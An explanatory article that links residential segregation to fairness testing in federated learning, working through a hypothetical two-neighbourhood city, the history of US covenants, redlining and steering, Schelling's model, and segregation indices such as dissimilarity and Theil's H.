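# Residential segregation and the link between race and neighbourhood in fairness research

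## Race, neighbourhood and fairness tests: the background

Residential segregation is the uneven distribution of racial groups across the places where people live. Fairness research in machine learning tests whether a model's decisions depend unfairly on traits such as race. Many datasets are divided by clinic, neighbourhood or state, and in a segregated city, knowing which part a record belongs to helps predict the person's race. A fairness test run within each part can therefore give a different result from the same test run on the whole city.

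A hypothetical city has 1,000 residents, half Black and half white, in two neighbourhoods. North has 400 Black and 100 white residents, and South has 100 Black and 400 white. Each neighbourhood has one clinic, and the clinics want a model that decides which patients get follow-up care. Neither clinic has enough patients to train a good model alone, so they train one together.

Race is the sensitive attribute, A, a characteristic on which the decision should not unfairly depend; here, either Black or white. The neighbourhood is the community label, C, either North or South. Y is the person's true need, 1 if they need follow-up care and 0 if they don't. Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the model's decision, 1 if it offers the care. The model computes Ŷ from the person's health data, and in some versions from A and C as well.

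*Post-Fair Federated Learning* (Duan, Tian and colleagues, 2024) uses almost exactly this setting. Each community is a neighbourhood with a single clinic, and Y marks whether a person is ill and therefore qualifies for treatment. This simplifies reality in two ways. Some patients see doctors in other neighbourhoods, so a clinic's records match its own neighbourhood only roughly. Nobody observes true need directly either, and a clinic's diagnoses miss people whose illness no doctor caught.

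### Training without pooling the records

Privacy law, cost and mutual distrust often prevent data holders from putting all their records in one database to train a joint model. Federated learning avoids this by moving the model instead of the data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A central server sends the current model to the data holders, called clients. Each client trains the model further on its own records and sends back the updated model. The server averages the returned models, weighting each by the client's share of all the records, and sends out the average for another round. North and South have 500 patients each, so each clinic's model counts for half. The records stay where they are, but privacy is not perfect. McMahan and colleagues point out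 that for some simple language models, an update reveals exactly which words a user typed.

In federated learning, the clients that hold the data often correspond to places. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish the phone setting, with up to ten billion clients, from a "cross-silo" setting with typically 2 to 100 clients. Cross-silo clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, or data centres in different regions. A hospital or clinic draws most of its patients from nearby, so its records describe an area even if nobody planned that. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, calls medical records a classic example of the problem of having many patients in total but records held in many separate health systems.

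The city with its two clinics is a plausible case, but such networks are not yet routine. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of cross-silo projects. They found that interest was growing under data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR and the US health privacy law HIPAA, but that adoption was still limited, more by organisational and legal obstacles than by the technical ones researchers tend to study.

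### Three ways to compare two races

Suppose the clinics have trained their model and it behaves as follows. The figures are invented.

| | Residents | Need care | Need it and get it | Don't need it but get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, North | 400 | 160 | 120 | 24 |
| White, North | 100 | 20 | 15 | 4 |
| Black, South | 100 | 40 | 30 | 6 |
| White, South | 400 | 80 | 60 | 16 |
| Black, whole city | 500 | 200 | 150 | 30 |
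| White, whole city | 500 | 100 | 75 | 20 |

Whether this model is fair depends on which rate one compares. Statistical parity (many papers call it demographic parity) requires the model to give a positive decision to each race at the same rate:

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=\text{Black})=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=\text{white})$$

The model offers care to 180 of 500 Black residents, or 36%, and to 95 of 500 white residents, or 19%. It fails the fairness test, with a racial gap of 17 percentage points.

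Equal opportunity looks only at people who truly qualify, and requires the same rate of positive decisions for each race among them:

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=\text{Black})=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=\text{white})$$

Of the 200 Black residents who need care, 150 get it, and of the 100 white residents who need care, 75 get it. Both rates are 75%, so the model passes a fairness test that requires them to be equal.

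Equalized odds requires the model to offer care at equal rates to Black and white residents, both among those who need it and among those who don't. The model doesn't meet this requirement because, among residents who don't need care, it offers care to 30 of 300 Black residents (10%) and 20 of 400 white residents (5%).

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds, partly because they thought statistical parity was seriously flawed. They objected that it can rule out a perfect model. In the example city, a model that gave care to exactly the people who need it would serve 40% of Black residents and 20% of white residents, so it would fail statistical parity. They also objected that the criterion allows a model to select people carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages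 selected match.

One argument for statistical parity is that it does not use Y, the record of who needs care, so errors in that record cannot affect it. If doctors miss more illness among Black patients, a test of equal opportunity that relies on diagnoses will not count the undiagnosed patients, and the model can look fair while those patients go without care.

Duan and colleagues choose equal opportunity because, they write, most legal standards require equal true positive rates (the share of qualifying people who get a positive decision). That claim seems too strong, because the "80% rule" that Hardt and colleagues mention from the legal literature compares overall rates of positive decisions, which makes it similar to statistical parity.

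### Fair where?

All three criteria leave open which people to count. Global fairness means that a criterion holds when the records of all communities are taken together. The formulas above are global as they stand. Local fairness means that it holds inside every community taken separately, so the formula gains a condition on C and has to be true for each value of it. For equal opportunity:

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=\text{Black},C=c)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=\text{white},C=c)\quad\text{for every }c$$

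In North, the model reaches 120 of 160 Black residents in need and 15 of 20 white ones. In South, it reaches 30 of 40 Black residents in need and 60 of 80 white ones. All four rates are 75%, so the model meets equal opportunity both locally and globally. The local and global results agree because the model in this example serves each race at the same rate in both neighbourhoods, which the definitions don't guarantee.

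There are good reasons to want both local and global fairness. A clinic working alone can check only its own records, so the local test is the natural one in a federated system. Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, add that the model is also used at the clients. A patient in South, for example, encounters the model only in South's clinic. A hospital network, however, is responsible for everyone it serves. Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, argue that such a network needs both, since US law requires it to be fair across all its patients while each hospital must also be fair to its own.

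Clinics can test global fairness without giving up their records. In *FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021), each client (here, a clinic) computes its own contribution to the citywide gap, and the server adds up the contributions with a cryptographic protocol that hides the individual numbers. The clinics still need an incentive to take part.

Community fairness is a different sort of requirement, because race does not appear in it. It demands that the model be equally accurate in every community:

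$$\Pr(\hat Y=Y\mid C=j)=\Pr(\hat Y=Y\mid C=k)\quad\text{for all communities }j,k$$

The example model makes the right decision for 427 of North's 500 residents (85.4%) and 448 of South's 500 (89.6%). It therefore misses community fairness by 4.2 percentage points, even though it satisfies equal opportunity in both senses.

The idea of comparing accuracy across neighbourhoods grew out of work on phones. In *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) proposed a training method that gives more weight to devices on which the model does badly. In their experiments, it raised accuracy on the worst-served tenth of devices without lowering the average. Duan and colleagues applied this criterion to neighbourhoods. They prefer it to equal opportunity, which ignores people who receive a service without needing it, so a city could satisfy equal opportunity while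 over-supplying some districts.

The terminology is inconsistent. Other writers call roughly the same requirement client fairness, and Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, list it as "performance distribution fairness", one of seven notions of fairness in their survey. A federated model reported as "fair" may meet any of these notions, and it can satisfy one while failing the rest.

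### Dependence, and why "correlation" is a loose word for it

Two variables are statistically independent when knowing one tells you nothing about the other. For race and neighbourhood, that would mean

$$\Pr(A=a\mid C=c)=\Pr(A=a)\quad\text{for every race }a\text{ and neighbourhood }c$$

or, in plain terms, that every neighbourhood has the same racial mix as the city. The example city is far from this. Half its residents are Black, but 80% of North's are and only 20% of South's. Under independence North would have 250 Black residents, and it has 400. Any departure from independence is dependence. It comes in degrees, and it implies nothing about which variable influences which.

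The fairness criteria are claims of independence. Statistical parity holds when the decision is independent of race. Equalized odds holds when the two are independent among people with the same need, and local statistical parity holds when they are independent among people in the same neighbourhood. Hamman and Dutta base their whole analysis on independence. They measure global unfairness by the mutual information between the sensitive attribute and the decision, which is zero exactly when the two are independent, and local unfairness by the same quantity within clients.

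Fairness papers often write "correlation" where they mean dependence, as both Hardt and colleagues and Hamman and Dutta do. The usual correlation coefficient measures how closely two numerical quantities follow a straight line, and neighbourhoods are not numerical quantities. If three neighbourhoods of equal size are 80%, 20% and 80% Black and are labelled 1, 2 and 3, the correlation between the label and being Black is exactly zero, although the label is a good predictor of a resident's race. Swapping the last two labels, so that the shares run 80%, 80%, 20%, changes the correlation to −0.5 even though no one has moved. This is mostly not a problem with only two neighbourhoods and two races, since swapping labels can change only the sign, but real cities have more of both. So "highly correlated" is best read as "strongly dependent", and measuring that dependence requires a statistic that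 does not depend on the labelling.

### The claim about segregation

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Duan and colleagues explain why a model that satisfies equal opportunity inside every community can still violate it over the whole population. They note that this problem would disappear if race and community were independent among the people who qualify. But in most of the real situations they care about, they say, race and neighbourhood are "highly correlated due to a history of racial segregation", so enforcing local fairness does not in general ensure global fairness.

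Duan and colleagues claim that past segregation tied race to neighbourhood, that this measurable link is strong today, and that because of it, local fairness does not guarantee global fairness. They derive the third claim in a few lines but give neither a citation nor a figure for the first two, which is common for background remarks in technical papers.

The mathematical part was not new in 2024. Ezzeldin and colleagues had already noted that local and global fairness match when every client's data follow the same distribution and can differ greatly when they don't. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (2023) includes a theorem that neither kind of fairness implies the other. Duan and colleagues added a reason to expect large differences between the two in practice.

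The claims that race and neighbourhood are statistically dependent, that segregation produced this dependence, and that it is strong can be assessed separately. Dependence alone is enough to break the fairness guarantee, so the guarantee would also fail if the dependence came from people sorting by income or language. The history matters more for deciding whether neighbourhood can excuse a racial gap. The strength of the dependence limits how large the gap can be. In a city with one neighbourhood 51% Black and the other 49%, the guarantee fails mathematically, but the failure would hardly affect anyone.

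The reason for thinking that the condition fails also doesn't quite match the condition. The condition concerns people who qualify (those with Y = 1), while the remark about segregation concerns all residents. In the example city, the people in need are segregated too, since 80% of the Black residents in need live in North and 80% of the white residents in need live in South. They might not be if illness were distributed across the neighbourhoods in a pattern that happened to offset the segregation. That seems unlikely, but census counts of race alone can't rule it out.

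## How residential segregation tied race to place

The "history of racial segregation" that Duan and colleagues mention took place mostly in the first half of the twentieth century. As Black Americans left the rural South for the cities in the Great Migration, white residents, developers, city councils and eventually the federal government confined them to particular districts. Segregation rose in every decade from 1900 to 1940, in both North and South, according to preliminary calculations for 134 cities that Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2023) cite in *The HOLC Maps*. The federal housing programmes that people often blame for segregation began only in 1933, so they can't have started it.

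### Ordinances, covenants and violence

Between about 1910 and 1917, dozens of cities passed ordinances that zoned housing by race, block by block. Louisville's ordinance barred Black people from moving into a house on a block where white people occupied most of the houses, and barred white people from moving onto mostly Black blocks. The US Supreme Court struck it down in *Buchanan v. Warley* (1917), a case about a white owner's contract to sell to a Black buyer. According to a teaching handout from Educating for Democracy (2021), the Court relied on the right to sell one's property. It did not rule that segregation itself was unlawful.

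The ordinances probably moved few people. In *The Origins of Urban Segregation in the United States*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) research summary, Shertzer and Walsh conclude that constant court challenges limited the ordinances' direct effect. Troesken and Walsh, in *Collective Action, White Flight, and the Origins of Formal Segregation Laws*, argue that cities had already kept the races apart through private norms and vigilante activity, and that white residents lobbied for laws only when those arrangements began to fail.

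Violence continued after the ordinances were struck down. When Arthur and Edith Lee, a Black couple, bought a house in a white part of Minneapolis, they were harassed, and the *Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder* still uses their case to illustrate the city's history. Attacks like this are hard to include in a regression because when a threat keeps a family from moving in, there is no move to record. Estimates of the other mechanisms therefore probably include some of the effect of violence.

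After 1917, the main legal tool of segregation was the racial covenant, a clause in a property deed that barred sale or rental to members of named groups. *Buchanan* did not apply to covenants because they were private contracts. Any owner on an all-white street could profit by selling to a Black family at a markup, but a covenant let white neighbours who opposed the sale sue. The property industry encouraged the practice. Under the 1924 code of the National Association of Real Estate Boards, agents were never to introduce into a neighbourhood people whose race would lower property values. *Conversations around race and racial justice* (MPR News, 2025) describes a template covenant written with the help of the US Department of Commerce.

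In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court ruled that courts could no longer enforce racial covenants, though owners could still write them until the Fair Housing Act of 1968. In *The Long Shadow of Housing Discrimination*, Sood and Ehrman-Solberg (2026) used the ruling to estimate the effects of enforcement in Hennepin County, which contains Minneapolis. Comparing land with and without covenants would mislead, because developers chose where to put them. But developers often wrote covenants years before the houses were built, so some neighbourhoods with covenants happened to be built mostly before the ruling and others mostly after it. The researchers compared these two groups, using only neighbourhoods built around 1948.

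Neighbourhoods with more enforceable covenants got slightly larger houses, and highway planners routed interstates further away from them. These neighbourhoods also stayed whiter. Where the share of houses built before the ruling was about 34 percentage points higher, the Black population share was 0.6 percentage points lower between 1980 and 2020, and house values were 3.1–4.4% higher in the 2010s.

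A gap of 0.6 points is small in absolute terms, but it amounts to 13–24% of the average Black share in these neighbourhoods, which was under 5%. The paper's abstract uses such figures to state that enforceable covenants account for 6–24% of segregation, which is easy to misread. The figures describe how minority shares differed between covenanted neighbourhoods, and can't show how segregated the county would have been without any covenants. Minneapolis also had few Black residents, and its covenants largely targeted Jews, Catholics and immigrants from southern and eastern Europe, so the effect may have been quite different in Chicago or Detroit.

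### The redlining maps and the federal insurer

Redlining means denying or restricting credit because of a property's location, including who lives nearby. Two federal agencies were involved in its history. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), founded in 1933, bought mortgages in default and refinanced them on easier terms. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), founded in 1934, insured private lenders against losses, which gave borrowers lower interest rates, longer terms and smaller down payments.

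Between 1935 and 1940, the HOLC graded neighbourhoods in 239 cities from A (safest) to D (riskiest) and coloured the D areas red. Local estate agents and lenders supplied the judgements, and race was one of the criteria. In *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021) asked whether the maps changed the neighbourhoods.

"The Effects of the 1930s HOLC 'Redlining' Maps" uses maps of 149 cities drawn by the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) to compare people living within a quarter of a mile of the same boundary, on either side of the line between a D-graded area, the lowest grade, and a C-graded one. In 1930, before the maps, the Black share of residents was already 6.4 percentage points higher on the D side, and by 1970 the gap had reached 13.8 points. But the gap had also been growing between 1910 and 1930, so this comparison can't separate the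 effect of the maps from the existing trend. The researchers therefore drew a grid over each city, picked out grid lines that the HOLC had not used as boundaries, and weighted them so that the racial gaps across them matched those at the real boundaries from 1910 to 1930. The gap across the grid lines had disappeared by 1960, while the gap across the real boundaries kept growing. By 1970 the difference between the two, measured relative to 1930, was 11.1 points, with a standard error of 3.1. Between 1990 and 2010 it was two to three points.

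The researchers also compared the two sides of HOLC boundaries that seem almost arbitrary, perhaps drawn along a street just to close off a shape. There was no racial gap across these boundaries before the maps, but by 1970 the Black share of the population was 9.1 percentage points higher on the D side. Because the HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, the researchers then compared 27 cities just above that size with 26 just below it. Home ownership fell in the mapped cities relative to the others, and the Black share rose.

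The economic historian Price Fishback and various co-authors dispute that the maps did this. They note that the HOLC had already made about 90% of its loans when it started mapping, so the maps could matter only if somebody else used them, and the agency kept them largely confidential. In *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021) examined who got loans. Because the FHA had destroyed its records, they collected more than 16,000 mortgages from county land registers in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro and matched the borrowers to the census.

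| | Black share of homeowners, 1930 | Black share of HOLC borrowers | Black borrowers with FHA-insured loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 4% | about 10% | 25 |
| Peoria | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0 |
| Greensboro | 22.9% | 21.5% | 1 |

The HOLC lent to Black owners at least roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the FHA insured very few of them. An FHA map of Greensboro has a red pencil line across the city, and nearly every insured loan lay on one side of it. The pattern of FHA insurance was the same before and after the HOLC drew its maps. The few loans the FHA insured for Black borrowers fit its rules, which favoured new housing in racially uniform areas. Eleven of the 25 insured Black borrowers in Baltimore lived in Morgan Park, a well-off neighbourhood with covenants that admitted only Black residents.

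Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues examined how the maps came to look as they did. In nine large northern cities, over 95% of Black homeowners lived in D zones, but white homeowners made up 92% of all homeowners there. In 1930, years before the maps were drawn, house prices were already 9% lower and the Black share 5 percentage points higher on the D side of boundaries between C and D zones. The researchers estimated that undoing suspicious clusters just inside the boundaries would remove between 4% and 20% of the concentration of Black households in D zones.

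That doesn't contradict Aaronson and colleagues, who study what happened after the maps were drawn. An accurate map can still harm a neighbourhood if lenders act on it. The important disagreement is over whether they did, and Aaronson and colleagues concede that we'll probably never know how far lenders used the maps. They also say that their estimates combine the two agencies' effects wherever both drew the same line. In Chicago, the one city where a comparable FHA map survives, about 82% of the population lived in areas with the same grade on both maps, so some of the 11 points may be due to the FHA.

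The arbitrary boundaries are harder for Fishback's side to explain. If the FHA worked from its own block-level data, it had little reason to treat the two sides of such a boundary differently. The comparison of cities is also hard for them to explain, since the FHA operated in cities of both sizes, though the comparison includes only 53 small cities. The FHA's exclusion of Black neighbourhoods is the better documented of the two practices, but the maps probably had a separate effect.

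How much the FHA's insurance mattered is also uncertain. In *On the Impact of Federal Housing Policies on Racial Inequality*, Ali (2022) used counties' distance from the nearest FHA office to estimate its effect between 1935 and 1939. Ali found that the insurance barely changed the racial gap in home ownership but noticeably widened the gap in home values. In *The Federal Housing Administration*, the historian Judge Glock argues that the agency looks biased towards white suburbs only because nobody compared it with private lenders, and that it tended to favour multifamily housing more than they did. If the private market was just as suburban, the FHA was less of an exception, but that wouldn't explain why Black families received only one FHA-insured loan in Greensboro, where about 1,300 of them owned homes.

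### Public housing and zoning without race in it

City governments also shaped segregation through public housing. In Chicago, the housing authority let aldermen veto projects proposed for their wards. Aldermen from white wards used the veto, so nearly all the new family projects went up in Black neighbourhoods. The authority also capped the number of Black tenants in its few projects in white areas. A federal judge ruled in *Gautreaux v. Chicago Housing Authority* (1969) that these practices were unconstitutional discrimination. The choice of sites affected where poor households lived for decades, because a tower block houses hundreds of them for as long as it stands.

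Exclusionary zoning can keep out groups with less money without mentioning race. A suburb can ban apartments or require large plots, which raises the price of the cheapest home there. The Supreme Court gave cities broad power over land use in *Euclid v. Ambler* (1926), and many local governments turned to such rules after *Buchanan*, according to Educating for Democracy. In *How Public Policy Intentionally Segregated American Homeowners* (2018), an interview published by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Jessica Trounstine argues that cities actively created segregation through zoning and urban renewal.

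It is difficult to prove that racial motives shaped these rules, since a town may want large plots for other reasons. The political scientist Sahn tried to do so by comparing northern cities that received different numbers of Black migrants between 1940 and 1970. According to PoliSciData's summary, the cities that received more migrants went on to zone less land for apartments.

### What estate agents show to whom

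Steering is the practice of showing buyers of different races homes in different neighbourhoods. Researchers detect it with paired testers, one white and one from a minority, who pose as equally qualified buyers and ask the same agent about the same advertised home. Since the testers have no preferences to act on, any consistent difference in the homes they are shown comes from the agent.

Turner, Santos and colleagues (2013) ran more than 8,000 tests of renting and buying in 28 metropolitan areas for the US housing department's fourth national study, *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*. Agents showed Black buyers 17.7% fewer homes than white buyers. Steering by neighbourhood was much weaker. In some tests the white tester saw whiter neighbourhoods, by about 17 percentage points, and in others the minority tester did, by 14 to 15 points. Averaged over all tests,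 the white testers' neighbourhoods were less than 2 points whiter.

Economists have read the tests differently. Oh and Yinger, in a passage quoted by the blog *Conversable Economist* (2016), conclude that every national study found steering and that steering has become more common. Christensen and Timmins (2022), in *Sorting or Steering*, reanalysed the 2012 tests and found that agents directed minority testers to areas with worse schools and more assaults. They concluded that steering alone could explain a disproportionate number of minority households in high-poverty neighbourhoods.

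Chen, Gangji and colleagues (2024), in *The Many Misspellings of Albuquerque*, found errors in that analysis. It treated different spellings of a city as different cities, so "ALBUQUERQUE" and "albuquerque" got separate statistical controls, and it counted testers of "other" race as white. The original analysis had found that agents sent minority buyers to areas where the share of high-income white households was 2.65 points lower. After both corrections, the difference was 1.03 points and no longer statistically significant. Chen and colleagues still accept that the data show discrimination, a point Christensen and Timmins (2024) stress in their *Response*.

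Paired tests probably understate discrimination, because the testers are unusually well qualified and the test ends before anyone applies for a mortgage. Even so, a difference of one or two points per visit is too small to have created a segregated city, though it could help to maintain one.

### Schelling's model

Around 1970, the economist Thomas Schelling asked how much separation could arise without these institutions. One version of his model uses only a chessboard and two kinds of coin.

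1. Leave the four corners empty and fill the other 60 squares with dimes and pennies, alternating. Each coin stands for a household, and its neighbours are the coins on the squares around it, at most eight.
2. Assume that a household is content if more than a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. On the alternating board everyone is content, since every coin has at least 40% like neighbours.
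3. Remove 20 coins at random, then put five back on random empty squares, tossing a coin to decide which kind each should be.
4. Some households now have too few like neighbours. Move each one to the nearest empty square where it would be content.
5. Repeat until nobody wants to move.

The dimes and pennies end up in separate clusters. In computer versions on larger boards with a similar threshold, households typically start with about half their neighbours like them and finish with 70% or more.

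Segregation spreads across the board because each move changes the surroundings of other households. A household with eight neighbours needs at least three of its own kind to stay. If it has exactly three and one leaves, it leaves too, which may cause another household to move. Each mover settles among its own kind and makes that area more uniform. No household wanted a uniform area, and all of them would have stayed in the original arrangement.

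Schelling also modelled a single neighbourhood, which comes closer to what people call white flight. Suppose a street has ten houses, all with white owners, and one owner leaves for a job elsewhere and a Black family buys the house. Of the nine remaining white households, the least tolerant will leave once there is one Black family on the street, the next once there are two, and so on up to nine. If a Black family buys each house that is vacated, the white households leave one after another until the street is entirely Black, even though five of the nine would have stayed with four Black families on the street.

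Schelling's model shows that mild preferences are enough to produce strong separation, but not that they did so in the United States. The coins can move to any empty square, while a Black family in 1940 faced covenants, hostile neighbours and a federal insurer that would not cover its mortgage. Dimes and pennies also have the same preferences and the same money, so the model can't explain why Black districts got the older housing and the worse credit. Many white Americans of the period were also far less tolerant than Schelling's households. The model does show that one can't infer a cause from a segregated map, because mild preferences, harsh laws or both could produce it.

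### Which causes mattered most

Income is the weakest of the main explanations. Black families earned less, so sorting only by what people could afford would have produced some separation. Suppose that in the example city 200 of the 500 Black residents and 100 of the 500 white residents are poor, and that all the poor live in one neighbourhood and everyone else in the other. The poor neighbourhood would be 67% Black and the other 43%. Even this perfect sorting by income gives a much weaker link between race and neighbourhood than the 80% and 20% of North and South. These figures are invented, and actual income gaps differ. But income also doesn't explain why Morgan Park's professors, who had money, lived in a district set aside for Black residents.

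White departures had a large effect on segregation in the early twentieth century. Shertzer and Walsh studied ten northern cities from 1900 to 1930. CityLab's *How Early White Flight Drove Racial Segregation* (2016) reports that they attributed 34% to white flight in the 1910s and 50% in the 1920s, probably meaning shares of the rise in segregation. Boustan's literature review, *Racial Residential Segregation in American Cities*, also considers Black self-segregation and organised exclusion, but judges that white households' individual decisions to leave mixed neighbourhoods appear to matter most.

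In *The Rise and Decline of the American Ghetto*, Cutler, Glaeser and Vigdor (1999) conclude from house prices and surveys of attitudes that segregation in the mid-twentieth century came from white people acting together to exclude Black people. By 1990, they argue, it came from white people individually paying more than Black people would to live in mostly white areas.

In *Choices or Constraints*, Almagro and Sood (2026) make the most direct attempt to separate the effects of housing restrictions and household preferences on segregation. They model Minneapolis in 1940 as a market in which developers decide whom to admit and households choose among the places open to them. Removing the restrictions on where people could live lowers the dissimilarity index, a standard measure of segregation, by 16%. Removing both the restrictions and households' distaste for minority neighbours lowers it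 by 71%. They conclude that preferences account for about three-quarters of the segregation and restrictions for a quarter.

"Preference" largely means white households' wish not to live near minorities, so the result doesn't support the idea that people simply chose to live among their own group. The study also counts immigrants from southern and eastern Europe as minorities. And it treats white preference as separate from the rules, even though for decades developers advertised covenants as a selling point and the FHA treated Black neighbours as a financial risk.

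White avoidance of Black neighbours seems to have been the largest cause of residential segregation, since it came before the laws and outlasted them. Public policy reinforced it. Racial covenants and federal mortgage insurance extended segregation to new suburbs, which could otherwise have started with a different pattern.

### Why the pattern outlasted the Fair Housing Act

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 banned discrimination in selling and renting homes, but it did not relocate anyone or change what people owned. Families who had bought in favoured areas still had more valuable houses, which they could sell or pass on, while families who had bought elsewhere had less to put towards a home in a white suburb. Ali's result matters here because parents whose homes are worth less have less to give their children for a down payment. The premium of 3.1–4.4% that Sood and Ehrman-Solberg found is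 a small part of such a difference, but it persisted some sixty years after *Shelley*.

House prices then partly replace covenants as a means of exclusion. Anyone may buy in an expensive area, but lenders require a deposit in proportion to the price. If white buyers pay extra to live in white neighbourhoods, as Cutler and colleagues found for 1990, the higher prices keep poorer households out.

Schools also tie race to place. Most American public schools admit children by address, so buying a house secures a place at a school. Aaronson and colleagues cite research showing substantial demographic differences between households on either side of a school attendance boundary, and larger differences in neighbourhood quality at school district borders. In *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974), the Supreme Court largely ruled out desegregation orders that crossed district lines, so a white family could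 avoid a desegregating school system by moving to a suburb in another district.

People's preferences about where to live also depend on who already lives there, and houses last for generations. Sood and Ehrman-Solberg think the covenants' effects lasted because of both the better housing and the first residents' influence on who came later, but they can't tell how much each contributed.

The racial gap along the HOLC boundaries that Aaronson and colleagues studied later narrowed, however, from 13.8 points in 1970 to 3.7 in 2010. They suggest that the Fair Housing Act and the lending laws of the 1970s may have helped narrow it, but they do not claim to have shown this.

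### South Africa's Group Areas Act

South Africa segregated housing by national law, as American cities had tried to do by ordinance. The Population Registration Act of 1950 assigned every person to an official racial group. The Group Areas Act of the same year let the government reserve urban districts for one group and made it a crime for others to live there. In 1966 the government declared District Six, a racially mixed part of Cape Town, a white area. It later removed some 60,000 people, mostly to the Cape Flats on the city's edge.

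South Africa's Group Areas Act tied race to place much more tightly than deeds and mortgage rules did in any American city. Someone who knew a Cape Town address in 1980 could usually name the resident's official race, though there were exceptions, such as domestic workers who lived on their employers' property. Parliament repealed the act in 1991, but the townships remained where the planners had put them, far from most of the jobs.

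## Measuring how strongly race and neighbourhood depend on each other

Duan and colleagues call race and neighbourhood "highly correlated" without giving a figure. For decades, sociologists have published segregation indices, which summarise how separately two groups live. The best-known indices also measure the statistical dependence between race (A) and neighbourhood (C), and the example city is small enough to calculate them by hand.

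| | Black | White | Total | Black share of neighbourhood | Share of all Black residents | Share of all white residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 100 | 500 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| South | 100 | 400 | 500 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| City | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

### The dissimilarity index

The dissimilarity index, D, compares the last two columns of the table, which show where the members of each race live:

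$$D=\tfrac12\sum_c\bigl|\Pr(C=c\mid \text{Black})-\Pr(C=c\mid \text{white})\bigr|$$

For the example city, D = ½(|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6. D is 0 when both races have the same distribution over neighbourhoods, that is, when A and C are independent. It is 1 when no neighbourhood contains both races. Many authors multiply D by 100 and would report 60.

Statisticians call the same formula the total variation distance between two distributions. D is the largest difference, across all possible sets of neighbourhoods, between the share of Black residents who live in the set and the share of white residents who do. Here the largest difference comes from North alone, where 80% of Black residents and 20% of white residents live.

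D therefore also measures how well someone could guess a resident's race from the neighbourhood. Suppose the guesser says "Black" for every neighbourhood in a set S and "white" for the rest. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for the two races, so that each race counts equally whatever its size:

$$\tfrac12\bigl[\Pr(C\in S\mid\text{Black})+1-\Pr(C\in S\mid\text{white})\bigr]$$

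The best S maximises the difference between the two probabilities, and that maximum is D. The best balanced accuracy is therefore (1 + D)/2, which is 0.8 in the example city, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Housing Patterns* gives the usual explanation of D, that it is the percentage of a group who would have to move for every neighbourhood to have the same mix as the whole area. This is right if only one group moves. If 300 of the 500 Black residents (60%) moved from North to South, both neighbourhoods would be half Black, but North would have 200 people and South 800. If the neighbourhoods have to keep their sizes, 150 Black and 150 white residents must swap places, or 30% of each group.

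*Metropolitan Segregation* (Logan and Stults, 2021) wrongly says that an index of 40 for Asian Americans means that 40% of them live in neighbourhoods where they are over-represented, although its methodological appendix gives the standard explanation. In the example city, 80% of Black residents live in neighbourhoods where they are over-represented, but D is 0.6.

### Mutual information and Theil's H

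Mutual information, I(A;C), measures how much knowing the neighbourhood reduces uncertainty about race. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a population with a Black share p, it is

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when everyone is of the same race. The example city as a whole has h(0.5) = 1 bit. Inside North the entropy is h(0.8) = 0.722, and South's is the same because h(0.2) = h(0.8). Someone who learns the neighbourhood is left with 0.722 bits of uncertainty on average, so I(A;C) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

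Theil's information index, H, divides this by the entropy of race in the whole city:

$$H=\frac{I(A;C)}{h(P)}$$

where P is the city's Black share. H is the proportion of the uncertainty about race that the neighbourhood removes. It equals 0.278 here too, since the denominator is 1.

A value of 0.278 can look weak to anyone used to D, although both describe the same city. Entropy falls slowly at first as a neighbourhood departs from an even mix, so H is often well below D. Hamman and Dutta give an example with two clients, one 90% women and the other 90% men. You can guess a person's gender from their client correctly nine times out of ten, and D is 0.8, but the mutual information is only 0.53 bits.

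The two measures constrain each other. Hamman and Dutta prove an upper bound on the statistical parity gap in terms of the mutual information between the sensitive attribute and the decision. The same argument works with neighbourhood in place of the decision:

$$D\le\frac{\sqrt{I(A;C)/2}}{2P(1-P)}$$

with I computed using natural logarithms. In the example city I is 0.193 in those units, and the bound comes to 0.62, just above the true 0.6. Little mutual information therefore guarantees a small D if the two races are of similar size. The guarantee gets weaker as one race becomes rare, because P(1 − P) shrinks.

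### From isolation to Cramér's V

The isolation index is the Black share of a neighbourhood's residents, averaged over Black residents. In the example city, 80% of Black residents live in a neighbourhood that is 80% Black and 20% live in one that is 20% Black, so the index is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

This number depends heavily on the size of the group. In a perfectly even city that is half Black, isolation would be 0.5, and in one that is 90% Black it would be 0.9. The usual correction subtracts the value for an even city and rescales the result so that complete separation gives 1:

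$$\frac{\text{isolation}-P}{1-P}=\frac{0.68-0.5}{1-0.5}=0.36$$
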